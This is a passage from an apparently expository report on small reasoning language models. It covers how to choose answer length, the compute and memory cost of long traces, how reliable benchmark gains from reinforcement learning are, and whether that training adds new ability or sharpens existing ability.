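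Their method, SmartThinker, estimates the best length for each problem from the group's own results. It assumes that the lengths of all answers and of correct answers each follow a bell curve, with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If correct answers vary less in length, accuracy peaks at:

> l = (σ₁²·μ₂ − σ₂²·μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

For example, if all answers average 12,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,000, and correct ones average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000, the estimate is about 7,400 tokens. SmartThinker penalises only correct answers longer than the estimate and scales the penalty so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. When every answer is correct, the penalty drops to zero, so the method doesn't push the model to shorten its answers to the easiest problems.

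Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curves are highly idealised, and a few correct answers give only a rough estimate of their spread. They still report cutting length by up to 52.6% while improving accuracy.

### What 50,000 tokens cost

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 50,000 tokens therefore does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations with its parameters, the same number as a 30-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000 tokens.

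Attention adds to the work of generating a long trace. The model caches two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It reads the whole cache every time it writes a token, so the total reading grows with the square of the trace's length.

OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* gives the configuration needed to calculate this for a real model. The model has 2.52 billion parameters, 42 layers, 16 query heads, and 2 key-value heads. Its parameter counts imply that each head uses 128 numbers. Each token therefore adds 2 × 2 × 128 × 42 = 21,504 numbers to the cache, or about 43 kilobytes at two bytes each. The table compares a 50,000-token trace from this model with a 5,000-token trace from Qwen3-32B, counting a multiplication and an addition as separate operations.

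| | MiniCPM5-2B, 50,000 tokens | Qwen3-32B, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with the weights | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations for attention | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.26 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cache at the end of the trace | 2.2 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Total data read from the cache | 54 TB | 3.3 TB |
| Uncompressed weights | 5 GB | 64 GB |

The small model does about twice as much arithmetic in total and reads 16 times as much from its cache. The reading usually matters more, because a recent data-centre GPU can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At that rate, reading 54 TB takes as long as about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is about 64 times as many as the small model performs with its weights.

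This comparison depends on how many tokens the large model generates. At about 20,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B would read as much from its cache as MiniCPM5-2B does at 50,000, and it would do several times as much computation with its weights.

Sampling several traces per problem multiplies the compute required. VibeThinker-3B's AIME 2026 score rises from 94.3 to 97.1 with a method that generates 32 traces per problem, has the model check five key claims in each, and chooses the answer with the most reliable support.

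### Whether a larger model is cheaper

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, tested this trade-off on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They limited the length of each model's traces, measured accuracy on AIME 2024, and calculated the computing work required, including reading the cache. Earlier studies had counted only arithmetic, which made small models look more efficient.

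When memory was included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models using the same resources, even at accuracies below 40%. The smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens. Below 14 billion parameters (7 billion for the R1 distillations), a larger model was a better use of extra computing than a longer trace.

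The main reason is that cache size grows much more slowly than model size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only about 18%. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, nearly three times the size of its weights, while Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB.

Newer designs weaken this argument. MiniCPM5-2B has about four times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B but needs less than half as much cache per token, because it has only two key-value heads. It is also far more accurate than the small models Sadhukhan and colleagues tested; its developers report 86.5% on AIME 2025. Applying the 14-billion threshold to it would therefore require new measurements. Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that sparse attention, in which each new token reads only part of the cache, allowed much longer traces with the same computing resources and raised accuracy by up to 60 points when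 those resources were tightly limited.

Their cost model also assumes a busy server that handles many requests at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. A phone usually handles one request at a time and has to read the weights again for every token. Under those conditions, MiniCPM5-2B reads about 305 TB of weights and cache for its 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3-32B reads about 323 TB for its 5,000, so the small model's disadvantage disappears. If both models' weights are compressed to four bits but their caches are not, the small model once again reads more than the large one, about 117 TB compared with 83 TB.

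The large model is too big for a phone, though, because even its compressed weights take up 16 GB. At MiniCPM5-2B's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, its cache alone takes up 5.6 GB, nearly all the memory an app can use on the 12 GB iPhone discussed earlier. At 50 tokens per second, a 50,000-token answer takes almost 17 minutes.

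## Measured gains on mathematics and code

Reasoning training greatly raises small models' scores on contest mathematics. It improves code scores less reliably, and scores on questions that need broad knowledge only slightly. Many of the figures depend on an exam with 30 problems, so it is easier to show that a model improved than to measure by how much.

### The same model before and after training

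The clearest evidence comes from comparing a model with its starting model on the same test. The table below does this for models from earlier sections and from two other projects. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, trained two Qwen3 models to work through problems in Python and read the output. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation with GRPO for $42 and named the resulting models Open-RS. Codeforces and APPS are collections of programming problems. A dash means the developers don't give the number of samples alongside the scores.

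| Model | Training | Test | Before | After | Samples per problem | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Imitation, then MGPO | AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | – | Xu, Zhou and colleagues |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Imitation, then MGPO | LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 | – | Xu, Zhou and colleagues |
| R1 distillation, 1.5B (JustRL) | GRPO, 4,380 steps | AIME 2024 | 29.9 | 52.6 | 32 | He, Qu and colleagues |
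| R1 distillation, 1.5B (Open-RS3) | GRPO, 50 steps | AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 46.7 | apparently 1 | Dang and Ngo; "before" from other teams |
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | GRPO on word problems | MATH-500 | 70.8 | 75.7 | 5 or more | Ghosh and colleagues |
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | GRPO on code | Codeforces | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5 or more | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Mini, 4B | GRPO on code | APPS | 8.8 | 6.6 | 5 or more | Ghosh and colleagues |
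| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation, then GRPO, with Python | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 16 | Hwang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Imitation, then GRPO, with Python | AIME 2025 | 73.1 | 85.8 | 16 | Hwang and colleagues |
| MiniCPM5-2B | GRPO | AIME 2025 | about 61 | about 74 | – | MiniCPM RL Team |
| MiniCPM5-2B | GRPO with a critic | AIME 2025 | about 61 | 81 | – | MiniCPM RL Team |

VibeThinker-3B is missing because its developers published no scores for its starting model.

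VibeThinker-1.5B made the largest gain, 70 points, but its base model had no reasoning training. The base model scored 0.0 on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that it rarely wrote a program the test could run, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format. The models that could already reason gained between 13 and 23 points on AIME.

A reported gain can more than double depending on the starting point used for comparison. Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model initially averaged 65.0% over five mathematics contests. Imitation training taught it the new format but lowered its average to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.1%. The gain is therefore 30 points when measured from the end of imitation training, but 13 points when measured from the original model. Access to Python alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the original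 model did slightly worse with the interpreter (62.6%).

### Noise on a 30-problem exam

If a model answers n problems once each and its true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is:

> SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

On a 30-problem AIME set, the score of a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. In about 95% of single runs, the model would solve between 10 and 20 problems.

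Running the exam many times removes only some of this uncertainty. If the model has an even chance on every problem, averaging 64 runs cuts the error to 1.1 points. But if it always solves the same 15 problems and never the other 15, every run gives 50%, and its score on 30 different problems could still easily be 9 points higher or lower.

Hwang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, which few developers do. Even with 16 samples per problem, the intervals for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 are wide, at 35.0 ± 14.2 before training and 50.2 ± 14.9 after. The gain is more certain than their overlap suggests, because both scores come from the same problems and an unusually hard set would have lowered both. Averaged over all five contests, the scores are 32.2 ± 5.5 before training and 42.8 ± 5.5 after.

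Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores change when only the test conditions change. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but scores from independent runs on a 30-problem test can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is more likely a range.

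Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on five different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how hardware can affect results even at temperature zero. Rounding depends on the number and type of GPUs and on how many requests they process together. A tiny rounding difference can change an early token, after which the two traces diverge.

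Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Developers had been using from one to 64 runs, with token limits from 3,000 to about 33,000.

### The 14 problems behind Open-RS

Open-RS shows how these problems can combine. Dang and Ngo reported that their third model, Open-RS3, scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 (14 of 30 problems), ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 44.6%. Their other two models each scored 30.0% (9 problems), about the same as the starting model's 28.8%.

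Hochlehnert and colleagues list Open-RS as using 32 samples per problem. But all six of its scores on AIME and AMC 2023, a 40-problem contest, correspond to whole numbers of problems solved. Averages over 32 runs would rarely do so. Dang and Ngo probably compared single runs of their Open-RS models with other teams' averages.

If training had no effect and each model's true accuracy were 30%, a single run would still solve 14 or more problems about 4% of the time, and at least one of three models would do so about one time in nine. These figures are somewhat too high because they assume all problems are equally hard. Still, a lucky run could realistically explain a result that beat o1-preview by less than one problem.

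Open-RS3's gains on the larger tests varied. It gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on a set of 272 science problems. It also gained 8 points on OlympiadBench, which is too much to be chance on a test of 675 problems. However, the baseline score came from another team's tests, and all three Open-RS models scored between 51% and 53% on OlympiadBench despite differences in their training. Different test conditions could explain the gain just as well as better reasoning.

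The choice of checkpoint is another concern. Dang and Ngo tracked accuracy on AMC 2023 and MATH-500 during training and saw it peak within 100 steps, then fall. They took their final models from steps 100, 50 and 50, and reported results on the same two tests. They don't explain why they chose those steps. If they chose the ones with the best scores, as Tina's developers did, the results are biased in their models' favour.

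### What happened when others repeated the tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested recent models under one set of conditions and could not reproduce the Open-RS gains. More generally, the gains from reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation were within the range of the model's run-to-run variation before this training. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from Qwen's pretrained mathematics models, but the resulting models often scored lower than instruction-tuned ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did markedly worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests overfitting to the older exam. Gains from imitation were more robust than those from reinforcement learning.

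Requiring a gain to exceed the range of single-run scores is a harsh standard, because averaging over many runs can reveal much smaller differences. The later JustRL, which trained for far longer, gained 22.7 points on AIME 2024 averaged over 32 evaluation runs, with a sampling error of at most 1.6 points for each score. DeepScaleR's gain of about 10 points also held up when He, Qu and colleagues tested it. The sceptical verdict fits short training runs like Open-RS, but not reinforcement learning on small distilled models in general.

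An understated starting score can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official figures and with the standardized retests, and found possible discrepancies. If developers test the starting model with an unsuitable prompt or answer format, training may only teach it the format. Chandak and colleagues ask developers to release the individual answers behind their scores so that others can check for this.

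### Questions the models had already seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for it by showing models the beginning of a question and asking them to complete it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions. Another model did so for only 3.8%, so the endings weren't easy to guess. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions in this way.

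Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 63.8% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 80% of each one. Some questions can still be solved without their last few words, so this figure overstates memorization. Together, the results are still strong evidence that many of these questions were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports similar results for Qwen3.

This affects much of the work on small models. JustRL, DeepScaleR and Open-RS all start from an R1 distillation of a smaller model in the same Qwen2.5-Math series, so their scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 are suspect as measures of reasoning.

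No direct rebuttal of the completion test seems to have appeared, but there is a reason not to dismiss the gains. Contamination raises the score before training as well as after it, so it doesn't automatically inflate the difference. It could still inflate the difference if reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce an answer it has partly memorized.

Timing is the stronger reason to doubt that memorization explains these gains. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in 2024, so their pretraining can't have included AIME 2025, on which VibeThinker-1.5B, built on one of those models, rose from 4.3% to 74.4%. Scores also don't generally collapse on newer exams. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025, got 36.7% on AIME 2025 and 41.0% on AIME 2026, which took place after its release. Most of the other small models also did better on the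 2026 exam. That exam may have been easier, but memorizing the 2025 problems can't have helped these models much.

Comparing dates doesn't rule out the possibility that test problems leaked into later training data. VibeThinker-3B's filter checked for strings of words shared with the tests, so it would miss a reworded or translated problem.

### VibeThinker-3B and its larger rivals

The next table compares different models, so differences in training data, token limits and test conditions affect the scores. Xu and colleagues published these scores in June 2026. They averaged VibeThinker-3B's results over 64 samples per problem on AIME, 16 on IMO-AnswerBench and GPQA-Diamond, and 8 on code. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench is a harder set of programming-contest problems.

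| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B beats Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 by less than one problem, but AIME has become too easy to separate models this good. On IMO-AnswerBench, which is harder and larger, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 6.7 points, while VibeThinker-3B is close to DeepSeek V3.2 and nearly 28 points ahead of Qwen3.5-4B. If it holds up, this is a remarkable result for a model with 3 billion parameters.

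VibeThinker-3B also leads the small models on AIME 2025, with 91.4%. MiniCPM5-2B's developers report 86.5% for their finished model, and Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scores 85.8% using Python.

No independent test of VibeThinker-3B seems to exist. Raschka examined the technical report in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* but did not rerun the tests. He points out that the scores for rival models come from company reports and public leaderboards, not from one shared test.

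Hwang and colleagues' results show how much a shared test can change the numbers. They retested three of the models that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer:

| Model | Test | In Xu and colleagues' report | Retested by Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 81.3 | 73.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 7B | AIME 2026 | 80.2 | 72.1 |
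| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 80.6 |

The token limit probably explains much of the drop. In its own tests, VibeThinker-3B had no limit beyond its maximum length, so it might also lose points under the same conditions. A fair comparison would need the same token limit for every model.

The closest thing to an outside check is an evaluation on LeetCode, a programming contest website, because the problems were new and the developers didn't write the hidden tests. Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker-3B write Python solutions to problems from eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, and 123 of its 128 first submissions passed. GPT-5.2 passed on 122, Gemini 3 Flash on 124 and GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128.

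The 128 submissions cover only 32 different problems, with four attempts at each. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, where many other models also scored exactly 12 out of 16, presumably because none of them could solve one of the problems. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, scores higher than VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench (85.5%) and OJBench (55.0%), yet only 98 of its LeetCode submissions passed. The other models' results appear to come from a public leaderboard, where the models may have run with different settings. The test is poor evidence that VibeThinker-3B programs better than GLM-5, though it is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new contest problems.

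### Contest code and everyday code

Reasoning training improves code less consistently than mathematics. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved about 80% of the mathematics results but only 17 of 36 code results, about the number expected if the training had no effect on average. The effect on code varied widely between models. The R1 distillation improved on all three code tests, while Nemotron-Mini mostly got worse.

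Ghosh and colleagues then retrained Nemotron-Mini, limiting which parts of the model could change and doubling the reward for correct code. Its APPS score rose to 11.8%, compared with 8.8% before any training. The early failure was therefore at least partly due to their settings rather than the model's size. But they made these changes after seeing the first runs fail and don't report repeated runs for the new version.

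VibeThinker-3B's results show that a small model can become very good at contest code, but it falls further behind Gemini 3 Pro as problems get harder. It trails by 7 points on LiveCodeBench and by 20 on the harder OJBench.

Contest problems also don't test most of what programmers do. Each one fits on a page, states exactly what the program must do, and usually needs one short file. Fixing a bug in an existing project means finding the relevant code among many files, working out what it is meant to do, and changing it without breaking anything else. To do this, a model has to run tools, read their output and keep track of the task over many steps.

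According to Raschka, the model's developers state in its documentation that they did not train it to call tools or to program as an agent. Xu and colleagues report no scores on such work. A score of 80% on LiveCodeBench therefore gives little idea of how well the model would maintain a real project.

Hwang and colleagues show that small models can learn to use one tool well. Their 4-billion-parameter model called Python about six times per problem, took 99.2% of its final answers from the program's output, and usually recovered when its code failed. But each task was a self-contained mathematics problem with a single checkable answer. That is very different from a task with hundreds of tool calls, where an early mistake may not show up until much later.

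### Questions that need knowledge

Gains are weakest on multiple-choice questions about science and general reasoning. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, most scores on these questions did not improve, and some of the improvements are hard to interpret. The R1 distillation's score rose from 7.9% to 10.7% on the main GPQA set, which includes GPQA-Diamond, but random guessing would score about 25%. The model must have been failing to give a usable answer to most questions, and training may only have made it fail less often.

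VibeThinker-3B scores much higher but has the same weakness, since GPQA-Diamond is the only test in the table above where it trails Qwen3.5-4B. Sampling 32 traces and checking their key claims raises its score by 6.1 points on HMMT 2025, a university-run mathematics contest for high-school students, but by only 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The smaller gain would make sense if the model often lacks a fact it needs, since checking a trace can't supply it.

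Short factual questions would test knowledge more directly than GPQA-Diamond does, but Xu and colleagues report no scores on any.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that checkable reasoning consists of a fairly small set of reusable skills, such as searching, keeping track of constraints and correcting errors, which a few billion parameters can hold. Each additional fact, however, takes up space and helps with few other questions. If this is right, small models could match large ones at reasoning but would always fall behind on facts.

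The AIME and GPQA-Diamond results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler explanation. VibeThinker-3B's developers trained it mainly on mathematics and code, and models tend to do best on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. GPQA-Diamond scores are also only loosely related to model size. For example, Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with a fifth of the parameters.

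The OJBench result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. VibeThinker-3B gets about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's score, though a small model should do about as well as a large one on contest programming, which needs few outside facts and has answers that are easy to check. It also gets about two-thirds on GPQA-Diamond, after subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn. Xu and colleagues could reply that hard contests require knowledge of many specialised algorithms. That may be true, but it makes reasoning harder to separate from knowledge, and competition mathematics also depends on known theorems and tricks.

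Testing the hypothesis properly would require training models of several sizes with the same data and methods. If reasoning scores kept rising with size as steeply as factual recall, it would be wrong. Comparing VibeThinker-1.5B with VibeThinker-3B isn't an adequate test, because the developers changed the starting model and the training as well as the size.

Researchers could also add the relevant facts to each GPQA-Diamond question. If missing knowledge causes the gap between small and large models, the gap should then shrink. To test the other half of the claim, researchers could use new puzzles that need no outside facts and look nothing like contest problems. If VibeThinker-3B fell far behind larger models on those, its success in contests would seem to come more from a store of familiar methods than from a compact ability to reason.

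## Whether the training adds ability or brings out what was there

Reinforcement learning raises the share of contest problems that a small model solves on its first attempt, but researchers disagree about why. Some argue that training makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, while others argue that it lets the model build solutions the starting model could not reach. If the first group is right, longer training won't help with the kinds of problems a model never solves, and the developer needs a better starting model or a teacher model.

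A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so whether it could find a solution before training is a matter of degree. If a solution already turned up once in 50 attempts, reinforcement learning only had to make it more common. But it makes little sense to say the model could already find a solution that would have turned up once in a billion attempts.

### Measuring what a model can reach

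Researchers usually measure reach by pass@k with a large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers to the problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

> pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting c/n = 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67, but this shortcut is too low on average.

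Average accuracy and reach can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and training perfects the model on one while ruining it on the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.98 |
| After training | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The trained model scores nearly twice as high as the starting model on one attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at three. GRPO could plausibly cause this. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight answers are all wrong and give no signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters. If those problems reward direct calculation and the hard one needs a search through cases, training can make the model less likely to search.

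### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that training brings out ability the model already had. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, mostly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled 128 to 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem.

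The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared on code problems and on mathematics problems with images.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

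| GRPO steps | Training problems | Test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By step 450, pass@1 on the test problems had nearly tripled, while pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. At step 150, pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, although pass@1 had already made over four-fifths of its eventual gain. Models trained with five other reinforcement learning algorithms, apparently compared at the same step, had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the starting model's 69.1%.

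Training for 450 steps at 128 problems per step goes through the training set about 29 times, so some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small dataset. But pass@256 also fell on the training problems, which ordinary overfitting wouldn't cause.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems at least once after training, but its starting model had solved those 19 and four more. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 23.

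Yue and colleagues then measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the starting model, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss that imitation training minimises. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the starting model's more predictable answers. They conclude that the starting model already contained these reasoning paths. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because the average can be low even if the starting model was very unlikely to take a decisive step. One token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the starting model raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%.

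### Narrowing in smaller models

Yue and colleagues did not test any language model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but they cite an earlier study by Dang, Baek and colleagues in which a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@k also fell when it was trained on GSM8K.

In *Back to Basics*, Li and colleagues report that GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation's average pass@1 over six mathematics tests from 46.3% to 49.4% but slightly lowered its pass@32, from 77.3% to 76.1%. Their own method, ProGRPO, raised both, to 58.3% and 78.3%. The two methods differed more in pass@32 on Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 57.1% to 54.7% with GRPO and rose to 68.5% with ProGRPO.

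*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested another remedy on Qwen3 and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A larger model rephrased each training question in three ways, and GRPO compared the answers to all four versions as one group. The different wordings led the model to try different methods, so fewer groups had identical rewards. The paper reports average pass@32 gains of 5.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 for Qwen3-4B, apparently over existing methods.

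The narrowing therefore depends on the training method. These gains still don't prove that the models learned anything new, because 32 attempts are too few to rule out that they could already solve the problems. If a model already solves a problem 2% of the time, raising that rate to 10% takes pass@32 from 48% to 97%.

### Lucky guesses

When k is large, lucky guesses become a serious problem. A program that picked AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it would solve about 19 problems on a 30-problem exam. Yue and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per AIME problem for their curves, and their list of solved problems shows 19 for the trained model.

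This means the counts alone can't establish what either model can work out. It isn't an estimate of how many solutions were lucky, because models don't guess evenly across that range or on every attempt. The model with more varied wrong answers, usually the starting model, is also more likely to reach a right answer by luck.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading some of the traces themselves. On the GSM8K problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time, the starting model produced at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. Among the hardest of the rest, the starting model had a sound trace for five of six problems, with a seventh unclear, and the trained model had one for four of six.

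One of the two starting-model traces they print as correct shows how difficult such judgements are. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the model sets up a valid equation:

> 900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

The bracket adds up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. The next two terms add up to 905, but it writes 805. The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so a lenient marker might accept the trace. The model may also have partly remembered the answer, since the exam took place before its release.

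Coding problems are a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The starting models caught up with the trained ones on those problems too, so guessing probably inflates the AIME figures but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Training a small model for much longer

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. The main attempt to find out is NVIDIA's ProRL project, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle.

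The developers kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. When scores fell or stopped rising, they replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to its starting point. The finished model gained about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on code, 25 on science and 55 on puzzles.

The puzzles matter most to the dispute because pretraining probably covers them less well than school mathematics. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) cite ProRL as evidence that training adds ability because, they say, its gains came on synthetic tasks where the starting model was very weak.

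Part of that weakness came from the answer format, though. The puzzle prompts required the answer between special tags, but the starting model kept putting it in a box command, as it did for mathematics, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The 55-point gain combines learning the tags with any new skill, and *Scaling Up RL* doesn't separate the two. A fairer baseline would count the starting model's correct answers in either format.

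The same model often made no meaningful progress on harder puzzles, including some of the games. Its developers attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest adding fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues would predict much the same.

Even a run this long levels off. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from a ProRL checkpoint that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They compared more training of the same kind with training that used 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16:

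| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps with 16 rollouts | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 191 steps with 512 rollouts | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Their explanation could also account for the narrowing. An update that raises the probability of the correct answers in a group can lower the probability of correct answers the group missed. An approach the model uses 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The proof treats each answer as a single token and covers a single update, so it is only a rough guide to long traces. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, which gives the mechanism some support, but the starting model still scored higher.

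Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too few rollouts, not from a basic limit of reinforcement learning. However, their gains of 1.3 to 2.2 points took 174 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. Their main comparison also uses pass@1, which would rise whether training adds ability or brings out what was already there.

### Controlling what the model has seen

Experiments on ordinary models can't establish which abilities were there before reinforcement learning, because outsiders don't know what the pretraining data contained. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own model, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem requires a chain of arithmetic operations, and the number of operations sets its difficulty. Pretraining covered chains of 2 to 10 operations.

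An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result matched the reference. This removes most lucky guesses, including cancelling errors like those in the town problem. They then applied GRPO with training problems of different lengths and measured pass@128:

| Test problems | Starting model, given 128 attempts | Effect of GRPO on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | No gain from any training set |
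| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Gain when training uses 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Gain when training uses 11–14 operations |

The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues say such gains need training problems at the "edge of competence", which the model fails when given one attempt but solves when given many.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence for the second view. The model learned to solve chains longer than any in its pretraining or reinforcement learning data, which the starting model almost never solved. However, the trained model solved them by combining operations it already knew, and the experiment doesn't show reinforcement learning producing a new operation.

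In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the same kind of problem but changed the setting, for example from animals in zoos to teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to the new setting only if pretraining had included some simple two-operation problems about it. It was too little for these problems to make up 0.1% of the pretraining data, but 1%, or about 100 million tokens, was enough to let the model learn problems with up to 20 operations.

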